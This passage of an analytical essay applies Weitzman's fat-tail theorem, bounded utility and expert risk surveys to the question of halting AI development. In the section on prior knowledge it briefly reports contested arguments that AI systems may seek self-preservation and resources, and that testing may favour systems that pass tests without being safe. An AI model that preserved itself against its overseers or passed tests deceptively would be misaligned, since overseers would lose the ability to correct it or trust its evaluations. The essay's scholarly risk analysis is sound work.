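In the third case, comparing policies directly means comparing infinite losses. Millner avoided this by ignoring temperatures above some cutoff, finding the best policy, and then raising the cutoff. If the best policy converges as the cutoff rises, it converges to a = 1, the maximum effort. This result assumes that more abatement makes extreme warming at least somewhat less likely. If abatement didn't change the far tail, Nordhaus's asteroid argument would apply and the tail would not affect the decision.

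Millner's worked example takes γ = 2 from Nordhaus's climate model and g = 2 from a theoretical distribution of climate sensitivity by the scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker. The condition becomes 2 > 1 + 2(η − 1), which holds only if η is below 1.5. If η is higher and this tail describes a world where carbon dioxide settles at twice its preindustrial level, the best policy must hold carbon dioxide below that level. But if g stays at 2 whatever people do, the expected loss is infinite under every policy. That is almost unavoidable in Roe and Baker's model, because the tail comes from uncertainty about climate feedbacks, which abatement does not remove.

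The result is very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. The Pareto curve Weitzman fitted to climate sensitivity has a thinner tail, with g of about 4.

| Steepness of damages, γ | Finite loss with g = 2 if η is below | Finite loss with g = 4 if η is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6.7 | 1.15 | 1.45 |

The value 6.7 is Millner's figure for an alternative damage estimate by Weitzman. At η = 2, the value Weitzman usually assumed, the expected loss is finite in only one of the four combinations. An economist could move climate change from the first of Millner's cases to the third by changing the damage exponent, and there are no observations at 10°C or 20°C of warming to check it against.

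Millner also saw a physical objection to his example. When climate sensitivity is very high, the planet takes much longer to warm fully, so warming by any given date may have an upper limit. He didn't think this rescued the usual analysis, because consumption could reach zero at some finite temperature. When η is 1 or more, any chance of zero consumption makes expected utility minus infinity, whatever the shape of the tail.

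### Weitzman's own advice

Weitzman drew much milder conclusions than the third case would suggest. He called the theorem a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations where the possible losses have no known limit. But he also asked whether applying that principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and admitted he had no full answer. He proposed judging each danger separately, by a "rule of reason", according to how much prior knowledge and data people have about its worst outcomes.

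Weitzman tried this on two other dangers, genetically modified crops and asteroids. Some people feared that genes from the crops would escape and devastate wild species. He thought that unlikely, since countless mutations have already arisen in nature and wild plants are the survivors. For asteroids, astronomers know something about orbits and past collisions. He found no comparable reassurance for climate change, where people are adding greenhouse gases at a rate perhaps without precedent in the planet's history. He put the chance of 20°C of warming within two centuries at very roughly 1 percent, about 10,000 times the chance of a very large asteroid strike in the same period.

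Even there, Weitzman did not recommend maximum effort. He wanted economists to ask how much a policy would thin the tail and what it would cost. He also wanted more research into how fat the tail is, and into emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from Earth. As a rough guide to the cost of insuring against catastrophe, he noted that the United States was already spending about 3 percent of national income on a clean environment.

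In his reply to Nordhaus, Weitzman wrote that fat tails clearly favor more aggressive cuts in emissions than standard models recommend, but that how much more is far less clear. He added that his ideas did not necessarily support people who wanted "super-radical changes" almost immediately. Anyone who cites the theorem in favor of a complete stop to AI development therefore goes further than Weitzman did. They may still be right, since he was writing about climate change, but they need a reason beyond the theorem.

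### What the argument needs in order to favor a stop

For AI, let *a* measure how strictly development is restricted, from no restrictions to a complete stop. Under Millner's analysis, the recommended level of *a* depends on how the worst outcomes change as restrictions tighten.

| Effect of restrictions on the expected loss | What the analysis favors |
|---|---|
| Finite with no restrictions | Weighing costs and benefits as usual |
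| Finite once restrictions reach some level short of a stop | Restrictions at least that strict, then weighing costs and benefits |
| Finite under a stop and under nothing less | A stop |
| Infinite even under a stop, though stricter rules make the worst outcomes rarer | The strictest measures possible, including any stricter than a stop |
| Infinite, and restrictions leave the worst outcomes just as likely | Ignoring the tail |

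Only the third row supports a stop in particular. To show that it applies, an advocate has to show that a stop would thin the tail enough and that lesser measures, such as compulsory testing or a ceiling on capabilities, would not. Both claims concern how well particular policies work, and the bare argument for stopping includes neither.

The case for maximum effort is in one respect stronger for AI than for climate change. In Millner's model, maximum effort means that people today consume nothing. Stopping AI development would leave present consumption largely intact, and the main loss would be future growth. With η above 1, utility has an upper bound, so the welfare lost with that growth is limited. Someone who accepts such a utility function can therefore weigh a bounded loss against a possibly unlimited one.

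But if extinction counts as zero consumption, the same utility function makes the third row almost impossible to reach, because a stop would have to reduce the probability of extinction from AI to exactly zero. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not do so, since it lets owners keep up to 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities and could not exclude every secret project. That puts AI in the fourth row, where the analysis ranks policies by the probability of extinction alone, whatever their cost, as long as it is finite. A ban on those 16 chips would be better than the treaty if it lowered the probability by one in a trillion, and a ban on all computers might be better still. By the same rule, a government would have to continue developing AI if that lowered the total probability of extinction by one in a trillion, for instance by helping to prevent pandemics.

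## Is the uncertainty about AI fat-tailed in the same sense?

Weitzman's theorem requires a loss that can vary in size, with a probability for each size. Climate damage fits because warming could reach 3°C, 10°C or anything in between. Whether AI fits depends on which loss people have in mind. It could be human extinction, which either happens or does not, a disaster that kills anywhere from thousands to billions of people, or the loss of humanity's future potential.

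### Extinction as a single event

Suppose that AI either causes human extinction, at a finite loss of L, or does not. One adviser tells a government that the chance is exactly 10 percent. Another says that it is either 1 percent or 19 percent, with even odds. The expected loss is 0.1 × L on the first adviser's view. On the second adviser's view it is

½ × 0.01 × L + ½ × 0.19 × L = 0.1 × L.

Under expected utility, the government should pay the same amount to remove the risk in both cases, unless it can find out which probability is right before it decides. The same holds for any distributions of the probability p that have the same average, because the expected loss is that average multiplied by the loss, L.

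This situation has no fat tail in Weitzman's sense, because he classed every distribution with a finite range as thin-tailed. The probability of catastrophe, p, cannot exceed 1, and the loss is either zero or L. Uncertainty about p, however great, therefore cannot by itself make the expected loss infinite. Treating extinction as zero consumption can still make L infinite, but that result does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

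Many people would find the second adviser's report more alarming than the first's. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Weitzman suggested that his theorem might make a separate theory of ambiguity aversion unnecessary, since expected utility already penalizes uncertainty about the spread of an open-ended loss. But expected utility does not penalize uncertainty about the probability of a single event, so anyone who would pay more to escape the 1-or-19 percent case than the known 10 percent risk needs a different decision rule.

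When a danger recurs every year, uncertainty about it can lower the total risk. If the hazard of extinction is 1 percent a year, the chance of extinction within a century is 63 percent. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent a year, the average is still 1 percent, but the chance falls to 47 percent. At 1.9 percent, humanity would probably die out early, and the high hazard in later years would do no further harm. The decision depends on the average probability of extinction over the whole century, which nobody can calculate from the average yearly hazard alone.

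### Disasters short of extinction

An engineered pandemic, a failed power grid or a war that AI helped to start could vary widely in size. The distribution of deaths from such disasters could be fat-tailed, but only up to a limit of about 8 billion, the number of people alive.

A simple calculation shows how much the ceiling and the tail matter. Suppose an AI disaster kills at least 1,000 people, and the chance that it kills more than x people is (1,000/x)^α, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. Death tolls above the ceiling count as the ceiling.

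| α | A tenfold larger death toll is rarer by a factor of | Average deaths, ceiling of 80 million | Average deaths, ceiling of 8 billion | Chance that the disaster kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 64 trillion |
| 1 | 10 | 12,000 | 17,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 0.5 | 3 | 565,000 | 5.7 million | 1 in 2,800 |

All three tails are fat by Weitzman's definition. A planner can ignore the largest disasters when α is 2, but when α is 0.5, disasters that kill more than a billion people account for over four-fifths of the expected deaths. The world's population puts a ceiling on deaths, which limits the expected loss as Weitzman's floor under consumption does. The ceiling is much easier to defend, because the world's population is known quite accurately, while Weitzman could estimate his floor only to within a factor of about ten. The value of α is still an open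 question.

Nobody has the data to estimate α. Insurers normally use past claims, and a standard insurance model adds up losses of random size from a random number of events. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that even the simplest version requires an analyst to know something about what could go wrong. For a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and have to estimate only how often the drug causes it. For frontier AI, analysts cannot list all the events whose probabilities they would need to estimate. The simplest form of the insurance model also gives losses an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Replacing it with a fat-tailed distribution would be another assumption, with no more data behind it.

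Carpenter and colleagues want to fill the gap with organized guesswork. They follow the example of a US terrorism insurance program, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium across Atlanta. For AI, one group would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating the exercise would bring in catastrophes that no one had imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to correct complacency, since people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones, and also to restrain pessimism, since describing a catastrophe in detail can show that it is implausible. The resulting distribution of losses would be based on judgements.

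*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports such judgements from 272 experts, gathered by the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously and revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, but the figure is still so high that some of the answers probably reflect how hard it is to judge small probabilities.

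The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US policymakers use, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. We can therefore learn little about α from the answers. To estimate it, researchers would have to ask the same experts about disasters of several sizes, measured in the same units. For instance, if the experts thought a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity was five times as likely as one that killed everyone, their answers would imply an α of about 0.7 over that range.

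### A vast future, or something worse than extinction

The ceiling disappears if extinction also counts as the loss of everyone who would otherwise have lived. Leigh's lecture, in the Australian Treasury text, includes an estimate that a billion billion people could yet live for every person who has lived so far. The expected loss is the probability of extinction multiplied by the average number of future lives lost if it happens. If someone's beliefs about that number have a power-law tail with α at or below 1 and no upper limit, the average is infinite, and so is the expected loss, even if extinction is very unlikely.

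This comes closest to Weitzman's theorem. But the fat tail is in the size of the future, N, which multiplies the probability of extinction from a pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid as well as from AI. If the average of N is infinite, every cause of extinction is infinitely important, and there is no reason to single out AI unless developing it adds more to the total probability of extinction than stopping it would.

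Whether this tail exists also depends on moral assumptions that no discovery about AI would settle. Leigh noted that discounting lives at 5 percent a year makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now, so the distant future hardly counts. The unborn don't count at all on the view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody who exists.

Outcomes worse than extinction raise a different difficulty, because Weitzman gave death a utility of zero and did not evaluate anything below it. If a misaligned AI kept people alive in lasting misery, the loss would grow with the number of victims and the severity and duration of their suffering, and his lower limit of zero would not cap it. The argument from extreme tails is strongest for these outcomes, but it also has the least evidence there. In the best-known survey question about AI risk, respondents give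 a single probability for extinction and severe disempowerment combined, so their answers provide no separate estimate for outcomes worse than death.

Anyone who counts the value of the far future should also consider that it might be bad. Leigh cited an argument by O'Brien that the total welfare of animals on Earth may already be negative. If the future could be enormously good or bad, with fat tails in both directions, its expected value may not exist. In that case, an advocate of stopping AI can't assume that extinction would be an infinite loss.

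### What people know about AI

Weitzman's "rule of reason" compares dangers by n + m, the number of observations plus the strength of prior knowledge. For asteroids, n is high because there is a record of orbits and collisions. For modified crops, m is high because natural selection provides prior knowledge. Weitzman also listed "runaway computer systems" as a danger but did not analyze them. He thought none of the other dangers on his list was nearly as critical as climate change, but conceded that this view was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

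We now have a very large number of observations of ordinary AI failures, such as false answers or insecure code, but none of systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Observations also go out of date as the technology changes. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise in which RAND researchers asked teams to plan a biological attack, some of them with the help of a language model. The model made little difference, but that result is almost no evidence about the systems of late 2026. Weitzman's proof assumes that all the data come from one unchanging process. AI evolves much faster than the climate, and he wrote that the difficulty of learning about extremes applies "much more forcefully" when the process itself evolves.

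Prior knowledge is less reassuring for AI than for crops. The nearest equivalent to natural selection is that developers test AI systems and discard or retrain those that misbehave. This is evidence for safety, but testing favors systems that pass the tests, and those may not be safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reviews arguments that AI could be dangerous, including that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, and that almost any open-ended goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. These arguments are theoretical, and many AI researchers reject them. But nobody has a principle that rules out disaster from AI as convincingly as Weitzman thought natural selection did for crops.

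AI more capable than people is therefore a poorly understood danger like climate change, and probably less well understood, since climate scientists at least have a physical theory and a record of past temperatures. A low n + m is a reason to take fat tails seriously when disasters can vary in size. If extinction is treated as a single event, there is no unknown spread for n + m to describe, and ignorance has a more limited effect. Suppose someone begins by treating every probability of disaster between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then sees N new systems released without a disaster. Bayes' rule puts the chance of disaster from the next release at 1/(N + 2). After 100 safe releases it is still about 1 percent, and no finite record brings it to zero. This estimate is crude, because later systems are more capable than earlier ones and most people would not start from such an agnostic position.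 But it shows how a short safety record can leave a substantial probability of disaster while the expected loss stays finite.

### What experts estimate

According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), most experts who warn about extinction from AI claim that the risk is unclear and so cannot be dismissed, not that extinction is likely. But when researchers ask for probabilities, many of the answers are far from negligible.

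The largest source is a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 AI models the same question for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gave an adapted version to the audience of an event at Harvard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, while the skeptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting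 world events.

| Who answered | Typical estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | median 5%, mean 16.2% | middle 90% of answers from 0 to 70% |
| Harvard event audience, before the event | median between 40 and 60%, mean 50.5% | not comparable, because people chose from ranges |
| Concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration | 20% by 2100 | – |
| Skeptics in the adversarial collaboration | 0.12% by 2100 | – |
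| 241 AI models, November 2026 | median 10%, mean 10.2% | middle 90% of answers from 3.5 to 15.8% |

Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people use "doom" to mean different things. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites two recent estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

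None of these figures measures a frequency. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection bias and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. The Harvard result illustrates selection bias, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and framing, because the organizers had added a remark about AI developing "unimpeded" to the question. More than two years of progress in AI also separated the two surveys, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between 5 and 50 percent reflects a change of opinion.

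### What disagreement does and does not show

The spread from 0 to 70 percent is evidence of deep uncertainty about the probability of one outcome. It is not evidence of a fat tail, which depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. Experts could disagree completely about the chance of extinction in a world where AI caused no other disasters, and they could agree on that chance while knowing nothing about how likely smaller disasters are.

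The disagreement does affect which probability a government should use. A government that trusted all 1,321 researchers equally would use their mean estimate of 16.2 percent, which is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Similarly, someone who thinks the two camps in the adversarial collaboration are equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 10 percent, about half the concerned experts' estimate and more than 80 times the skeptics'. Some forecasters combine opinions with a geometric mean instead, which would give about 1.5 percent here. The choice of mean changes the expected loss by a factor of more than six, but the loss is finite either way.

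Agreement among forecasters would not settle the matter either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts for repeated forecasts about AI and found that disagreement between them accounted for only about half of the total variation. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all gave the same central forecast. The AI models in Kauk's study agreed with one another much more closely than the human researchers did, but Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including published surveys. Of the models' explanations, 18 percent mentioned surveys, forecasters or experts.

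The surveys are awkward for anyone who argues from extreme tails. They put the probability of extinction at 5 percent or more, which is not a remote tail event, and the case for caution can rest on that number if it is taken at face value. Dismissing the estimates as guesses leaves the probability unknown, but a decision about a single event still requires only the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is.

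### How AI differs from climate change

Physical limits may do little to cap the harm from climate change or AI. Weitzman argued that even if a law of physics capped the rise in temperature, economists know so little about the damage from extreme heat that the loss would still be practically unbounded. Energy supplies, cooling and the difficulty of shrinking chips limit how fast AI can grow, and Growiec and Prettner note that output cannot physically reach infinity in finite time. But these limits apply to the growth of computing power and output, and a system could cause human extinction long before it reached any of them.

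The two dangers also develop at different speeds. Weitzman allowed that climate change might offer somewhat more chance to learn and change course than, say, biotechnology, because its catastrophes develop more slowly. But he also noted that the climate takes several centuries to respond fully to greenhouse gases. People who delay action on climate change therefore face damage already on its way. By contrast, a halt to AI training would almost immediately stop new capabilities from appearing, although existing systems would remain in use. But people who delay action on AI may get little warning. Growiec and Prettner argue that developers would have to align a sufficiently powerful system correctly before it took control, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

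Human choice plays a larger part in the risk from AI than in the risk from climate change. In Weitzman's account, eventual warming depends roughly on emissions multiplied by the sensitivity of the climate. People can choose their emissions but not the climate's sensitivity, which has the longer tail. With AI, people decide what to build, how to test it and which decisions to hand over to it. An estimate of AI risk is therefore partly a forecast of politics, as Williams's condition about regulation makes explicit. Policy could thin the tail of AI risk more than it can thin the tail of climate sensitivity. Human choices could also fatten the tail, since competition may push companies to give AI more control than they would like, and some people may use AI to cause harm deliberately.

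The greatest difference is in the possible benefits. Burning fossil fuels provides useful energy, but nobody expects it to multiply the world's income many times over. Growiec and Prettner suggest that full automation could raise economic growth towards the historical growth rate of computing power, about 20 to 30 percent a year. At 25 percent a year, an economy would grow 87-fold in two decades. Forecasters have also become more open to very large effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups expected more impact from AI by 2040 in spring 2026 than they had in summer 2025. Their scale runs up to changes as important as the rise of humans, but it doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones.

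A fat tail of benefits matters little when η is above 1, because utility then has an upper limit. When η is below 1, utility has no upper limit and zero consumption is only finitely bad, so a sufficiently fat tail of benefits would make the expected value of AI infinite. The reasoning meant to justify stopping development would then justify continuing it at almost any risk.

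## What happens when utility is bounded?

The expected loss or gain from AI can be infinite only if utility is unbounded. Nordhaus illustrated the consequences of unbounded utility with a killer asteroid that might hit Earth and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. With a constant η above 1, any chance of zero consumption is infinitely bad, so society should pay the $10 trillion whether the probability of a strike is 10^−10, 10^−20 or 10^−1,000,000. In this model, society would accept any loss short of extinction to prevent extinction.

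Nordhaus thought this unrealistic. He proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on avoiding a statistical death. The probability then matters again. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Deflecting the asteroid is therefore worth $10 trillion if the chance of a strike is at least 1 in 8,000. If the chance is 10^−20, deflecting it is worth less than a tenth of a cent.

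### Why infinite utilities break the theory

The problem is older than climate economics. In 1728, the mathematician Gabriel Cramer discussed a game that pays 1 ducat with probability 1/2, 2 ducats with probability 1/4, 4 ducats with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds half a ducat to the average, so the average is infinite, yet Cramer thought that no reasonable person would pay even 20 ducats to play. One of his remedies was to count every prize above 2^24 ducats (about 17 million) as 2^24. The game is then worth 13 ducats, and raising the cap a thousandfold adds only 5 more. In 1934, the mathematician Karl Menger showed that for any unbounded utility function, some version of this game has infinite expected utility.

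Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, point out that infinite expected utilities contradict the axioms of expected utility theory, the rules of consistent choice from which economists derive the theory. Under one axiom, if option A is better than option B, A is still better after a small enough chance of something terrible is added to it. But if the terrible thing has a utility of minus infinity, any chance of it makes A worse than B. An advocate of stopping AI development therefore can't rely on expected utility theory and also claim that the expected loss is infinite.

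Arrow and Priebsch saw two ways to restore consistency. Economists can refuse to apply the theory to gambles whose tails are too fat, or they can bound the utility function. The first is awkward for anyone who thinks such gambles exist. *Weitzman meets Nordhaus* (Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues, 2011) shows that expected utility can rank every possible distribution of outcomes only if utility is bounded. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (Chichilnisky, 2000) describes a bounded utility function as a standard requirement. A government would still need another basis for deciding how low the bound should be.

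### A utility function with a lowest value

A small change to the usual formula is enough. Add a positive constant b to consumption:

u(c) = −(b + c)^(1−η), with η above 1.

When η = 2, this is −1/(b + c), so zero consumption has a utility of −1/b instead of minus infinity. The "Pareto utility" of Ikefuji and colleagues and the harmonic absolute risk aversion (HARA) function that Millner recommends are both this formula, apart from scaling. Relative risk aversion is now ηc/(b + c) instead of a constant. It is close to η when consumption is large compared with b and falls to zero as consumption does.

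According to Arrow and Priebsch, utility can have both an upper and a lower limit only if people become more averse to proportional risks as they grow richer. If that aversion stays constant, utility lacks at least one of these limits.

The expected loss is now finite even with Nordhaus's fat tail, in which the probability density near zero is proportional to c^k. For consumption between zero and some low level z, the contribution to the loss is proportional to

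∫₀^z c^k (b + c)^(1−η) dc ≤ b^(1−η) ∫₀^z c^k dc = b^(1−η) × z^(k+1)/(k + 1).

The inequality holds because (b + c)^(1−η) is largest at c = 0. The right-hand side is finite for every k above −1, which covers every probability distribution of this form. With k = 1 and η = 3.5, the usual utility function gave an infinite expected loss, but this one gives a finite loss. Marginal utility at zero is also finite, so the price in Weitzman's theorem no longer goes to infinity.

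Ikefuji and colleagues put the function into a simplified version of Nordhaus's climate model and added a random shock to output. When they replaced a bell-curve shock with a fat-tailed Student-t shock, the best level of present consumption changed by less than 0.01 percent in a case with moderate uncertainty and about 0.2 percent in their most uncertain case. With the usual utility function, the fat-tailed version has no solution because expected welfare does not exist.

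This was a gentle test. The model used a Student-t curve with 10 degrees of freedom, which is close to a bell curve, and in the moderate case a shock that cut output by 99% would lie about 15 standard deviations from the mean. Greater uncertainty led to slightly smaller cuts in emissions and much higher general investment. The shock in the model is equally likely at any temperature, so cutting emissions cannot prevent it, and people prepare by saving.

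### Is the bound arbitrary?

Weitzman objected that any such limit is arbitrary and that the answer depends on it, and this objection applies to b as well. In his reply to Nordhaus, he also argued that Nordhaus's criticism applies to Nordhaus's own climate models. Those models use a utility function with constant η, so if that function fails in extreme cases, their results must also depend on the choice of function.

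How much the bound matters depends on the tail. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, and smaller chances that it falls to a hundredth, a thousandth and so on, each less likely than the last by the same factor. The table shows the share of its consumption that a society with η = 2 would give up to remove all these risks.

| b, as a share of present consumption | Each step 100 times rarer | Each step 10 times rarer | Each step half as likely |
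|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 13% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 19% | 81% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 25% | 95% |
| 0.0001% | 9% | 35% | 99.8% |
| Zero (no bound) | 9% | everything | everything |

Weitzman's objection has no force in the first case, some force in the second, and a great deal in the third. An analyst who believes in the fattest tail but doesn't know whether b is 1 percent or 0.01 percent can conclude only that society should pay between half and nearly all of its income.

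Millner replied that, within some range of bounds, the answer barely depends on which bound is chosen. He assumed an extremely fat tail with η = 4 and found that the price of a guaranteed future unit varied by a factor of about 100 million across low values of his bounding parameter, but changed little once the parameter passed 1. That point corresponds to a b of four times present consumption in the formula above. Relative risk aversion at today's consumption is then only 0.8, well below the value of 2 that Weitzman considered plausible. Millner's result is a weak answer to Weitzman because its stability comes from assuming that people care little about ordinary risks.

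Millner's second reply is better. He cites a theorem of Chichilnisky's which implies that, if utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable events cannot change which of two policies is better. We can calculate how improbable they must be. If one policy is better by an amount d, and the best and worst possible utilities differ by R, then changing what happens in an event with a probability below d/(2R) cannot reverse the ranking. With η = 2 and b at 0.1 percent of present consumption, R is about 1,000. A policy that is better by 0.01, or roughly 1 percent of present consumption, therefore stays better whatever happens in an event with a probability below 5 in a million. Millner concludes that any bound, however low, makes the dismal theorem irrelevant to choosing policies. That goes too far, because a very low bound makes R so large that hardly any event is improbable enough to ignore.

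For human extinction, the bound is much less arbitrary than Weitzman suggested. People reveal how bad they think their own death would be when they accept a dangerous job for higher pay or buy a safer car. If we treat zero consumption as death and set η = 2, then b = 1/(λ − 1), where λ is Weitzman's ratio of the value of a statistical life to annual consumption. With his figure of 100 for λ, b is about 1 percent, which is the first row of the table. The lower rows also lose much of their meaning, because once people have starved, a further thousandfold fall in consumption doesn't make them worse off.

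This covers only what people would pay to protect themselves. Someone who accepts a risky job expects family, friends and country to outlive them, so the wage doesn't measure how bad the end of all three would be. It also leaves out people not yet born and outcomes worse than death. Weitzman's objection still applies to those losses, so the bound is best supported in an argument about the people now alive.

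### Adding up people who differ

Millner shows that society's utility may have no lower limit even if every person's utility has one. Suppose that everyone has the same consumption, c, and that each person's utility is −(b + c)^(−φ), where a larger φ means a more cautious person. Let b be 0.1 and present consumption be 1. At zero consumption, each person's utility is still finite, at −10 if φ = 1, −100 if φ = 2, and −1,000 if φ = 3.

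Now suppose that more cautious people are exponentially rarer, so that each increase of 1 in φ leaves about 37 percent as many people. At zero consumption, the same increase multiplies the loss per person by 10. The loss per person therefore grows faster than the number of people falls, and the most cautious people, however few, make the total loss infinite. In this example, the total becomes infinite once consumption falls to about 27 percent of its present level.

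Millner used this result to criticize Nordhaus's observation that societies spend little on asteroid defense. The small group that makes such decisions probably doesn't include the most risk-averse people. But the result holds only if there is no limit to how cautious people in the population can be. Among 8 billion real people, someone is the most cautious, so the total is finite, though a handful of people could still outweigh everyone else.

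The result also depends on how a planner compares one person's utility with another's. If the planner assigns everyone a utility of 0 at zero consumption and 1 at present consumption, the total loss from a fall in consumption cannot exceed the number of people. That scale seems at least as fair as one on which a single anxious person's death counts for more than a billion other deaths. Millner's example shows that we should be careful about adding up utilities, but it gives little reason to think that extinction is infinitely bad.

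### When a catastrophe changes the population

Weitzman's model does not include a population. Millner argues that the only way to apply it to a catastrophe that kills people is to treat its utility as the average among those still alive. That is average utilitarianism, which has strange consequences. If a disaster killed half of humanity and left the survivors exactly as well off as before, average utility would not change. Adding a miserable person to an even more miserable population would count as an improvement.

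Total utilitarianism multiplies average utility by the number of people. It avoids both problems, but it implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller population with excellent lives, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, under which

social welfare = number of people × (average utility − critical level).

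Adding a person is an improvement only if that person's utility would be above the critical level. In the example below, a life just worth living has a utility of 0, and the critical level is 2.

| Outcome | Average | Total (billions) | Critical-level (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people with utility 10 | 10 | 80 | 64 |
| Half die, survivors keep utility 10 | 10 | 40 | 32 |
| All survive with utility 1 | 1 | 8 | −8 |
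| Extinction | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Catastrophes that push consumption close to zero matter less when welfare accounts for population size, because few people could survive to experience them. If the population shrinks in proportion to c^θ as consumption c approaches zero, Millner finds that expected welfare is finite whenever θ > η − 1. With η = 2, the population only has to shrink faster than consumption does. He thinks this very likely, but notes that only a bounded utility function guarantees finite expected welfare for every possible risk.

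Average utilitarianism gives no answer for extinction because there is nobody to average over. The other two principles set the welfare of an empty world at zero, so the loss is whatever good people's lives would otherwise have contained. That loss is finite if the number of lives is finite. Critical-level utilitarianism has its own uncomfortable result in the third row, where it ranks 8 billion lives that are just worth living below no lives at all. A lower critical level would avoid this but come closer to the repugnant conclusion. Millner thinks the public should debate where to set the level.

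### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Philosophers have argued about the same problem without the economics. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) begins with a dying person to whom God gives a ticket. Suppose the ticket gives one more year of happy life, and the person can exchange it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them, the person has about two chances in 10^22 of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die at once.

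Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such prospects has at least one of three unattractive features.

- Reckless theories recommend giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. They favor making all 50,000 exchanges.
- Timid theories sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain in order to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They reject at least one of the exchanges.
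- Non-transitive theories deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They can approve of every exchange and still prefer the first ticket to the last.

The argument from extreme tails is reckless about losses, since it implies that society should give up any sure benefit to avoid a tiny chance of something bad enough. A theory with bounded utility is timid, because once an outcome is close to the worst possible utility, making it a million times worse hardly matters. Such a theory implies that society should accept that enormous extra loss to avoid a slight increase in the risk of a smaller one.

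In *In defense of fanaticism* (2020), Hayden Wilkinson argues that the alternatives to fanaticism, his term for recklessness, are worse. A theory that isn't fanatical has to turn down attractive trades like the ones above. It must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Sometimes it doesn't rank two gambles the way we already know we would if we learned more.

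If the value of the world is a bounded function of all the well-being it ever contains, each extra happy life adds less when there have already been many. Wilkinson objects that whether a government should take a gamble today could then depend on how many Egyptians lived well 4,000 years ago, even though the government can't affect them. This is a serious problem for a bound on the total value of history, but less of one for a bound on each person's utility, because a government can still add up people's utilities without knowing how the Egyptians lived. However, if the number of possible people has no limit, bounding each person's utility does not bound the total.

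Another way to avoid recklessness is to ignore very small probabilities instead of bounding utility. In 1934, according to Arrow and Priebsch, Menger found bounded utility unsatisfactory as a solution to Cramer's game and conjectured that people underestimate small probabilities. Ignoring very small probabilities fits ordinary life, since few people stay indoors for fear of meteorites. It would also save the $10 trillion when the chance of a strike is 10^−20.

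The rule has trouble with risks that add up. Suppose a government ignores any probability below one in a million, and a company plans 100,000 AI experiments, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The government would ignore the risk from each experiment, even though together they carry a risk of about 1 percent. It could apply its threshold to the whole program instead, but it would then need a principle for deciding which risks belong together. The threshold is also hard to defend, because a tiny difference in probability can decide whether a risk counts in full or not at all.

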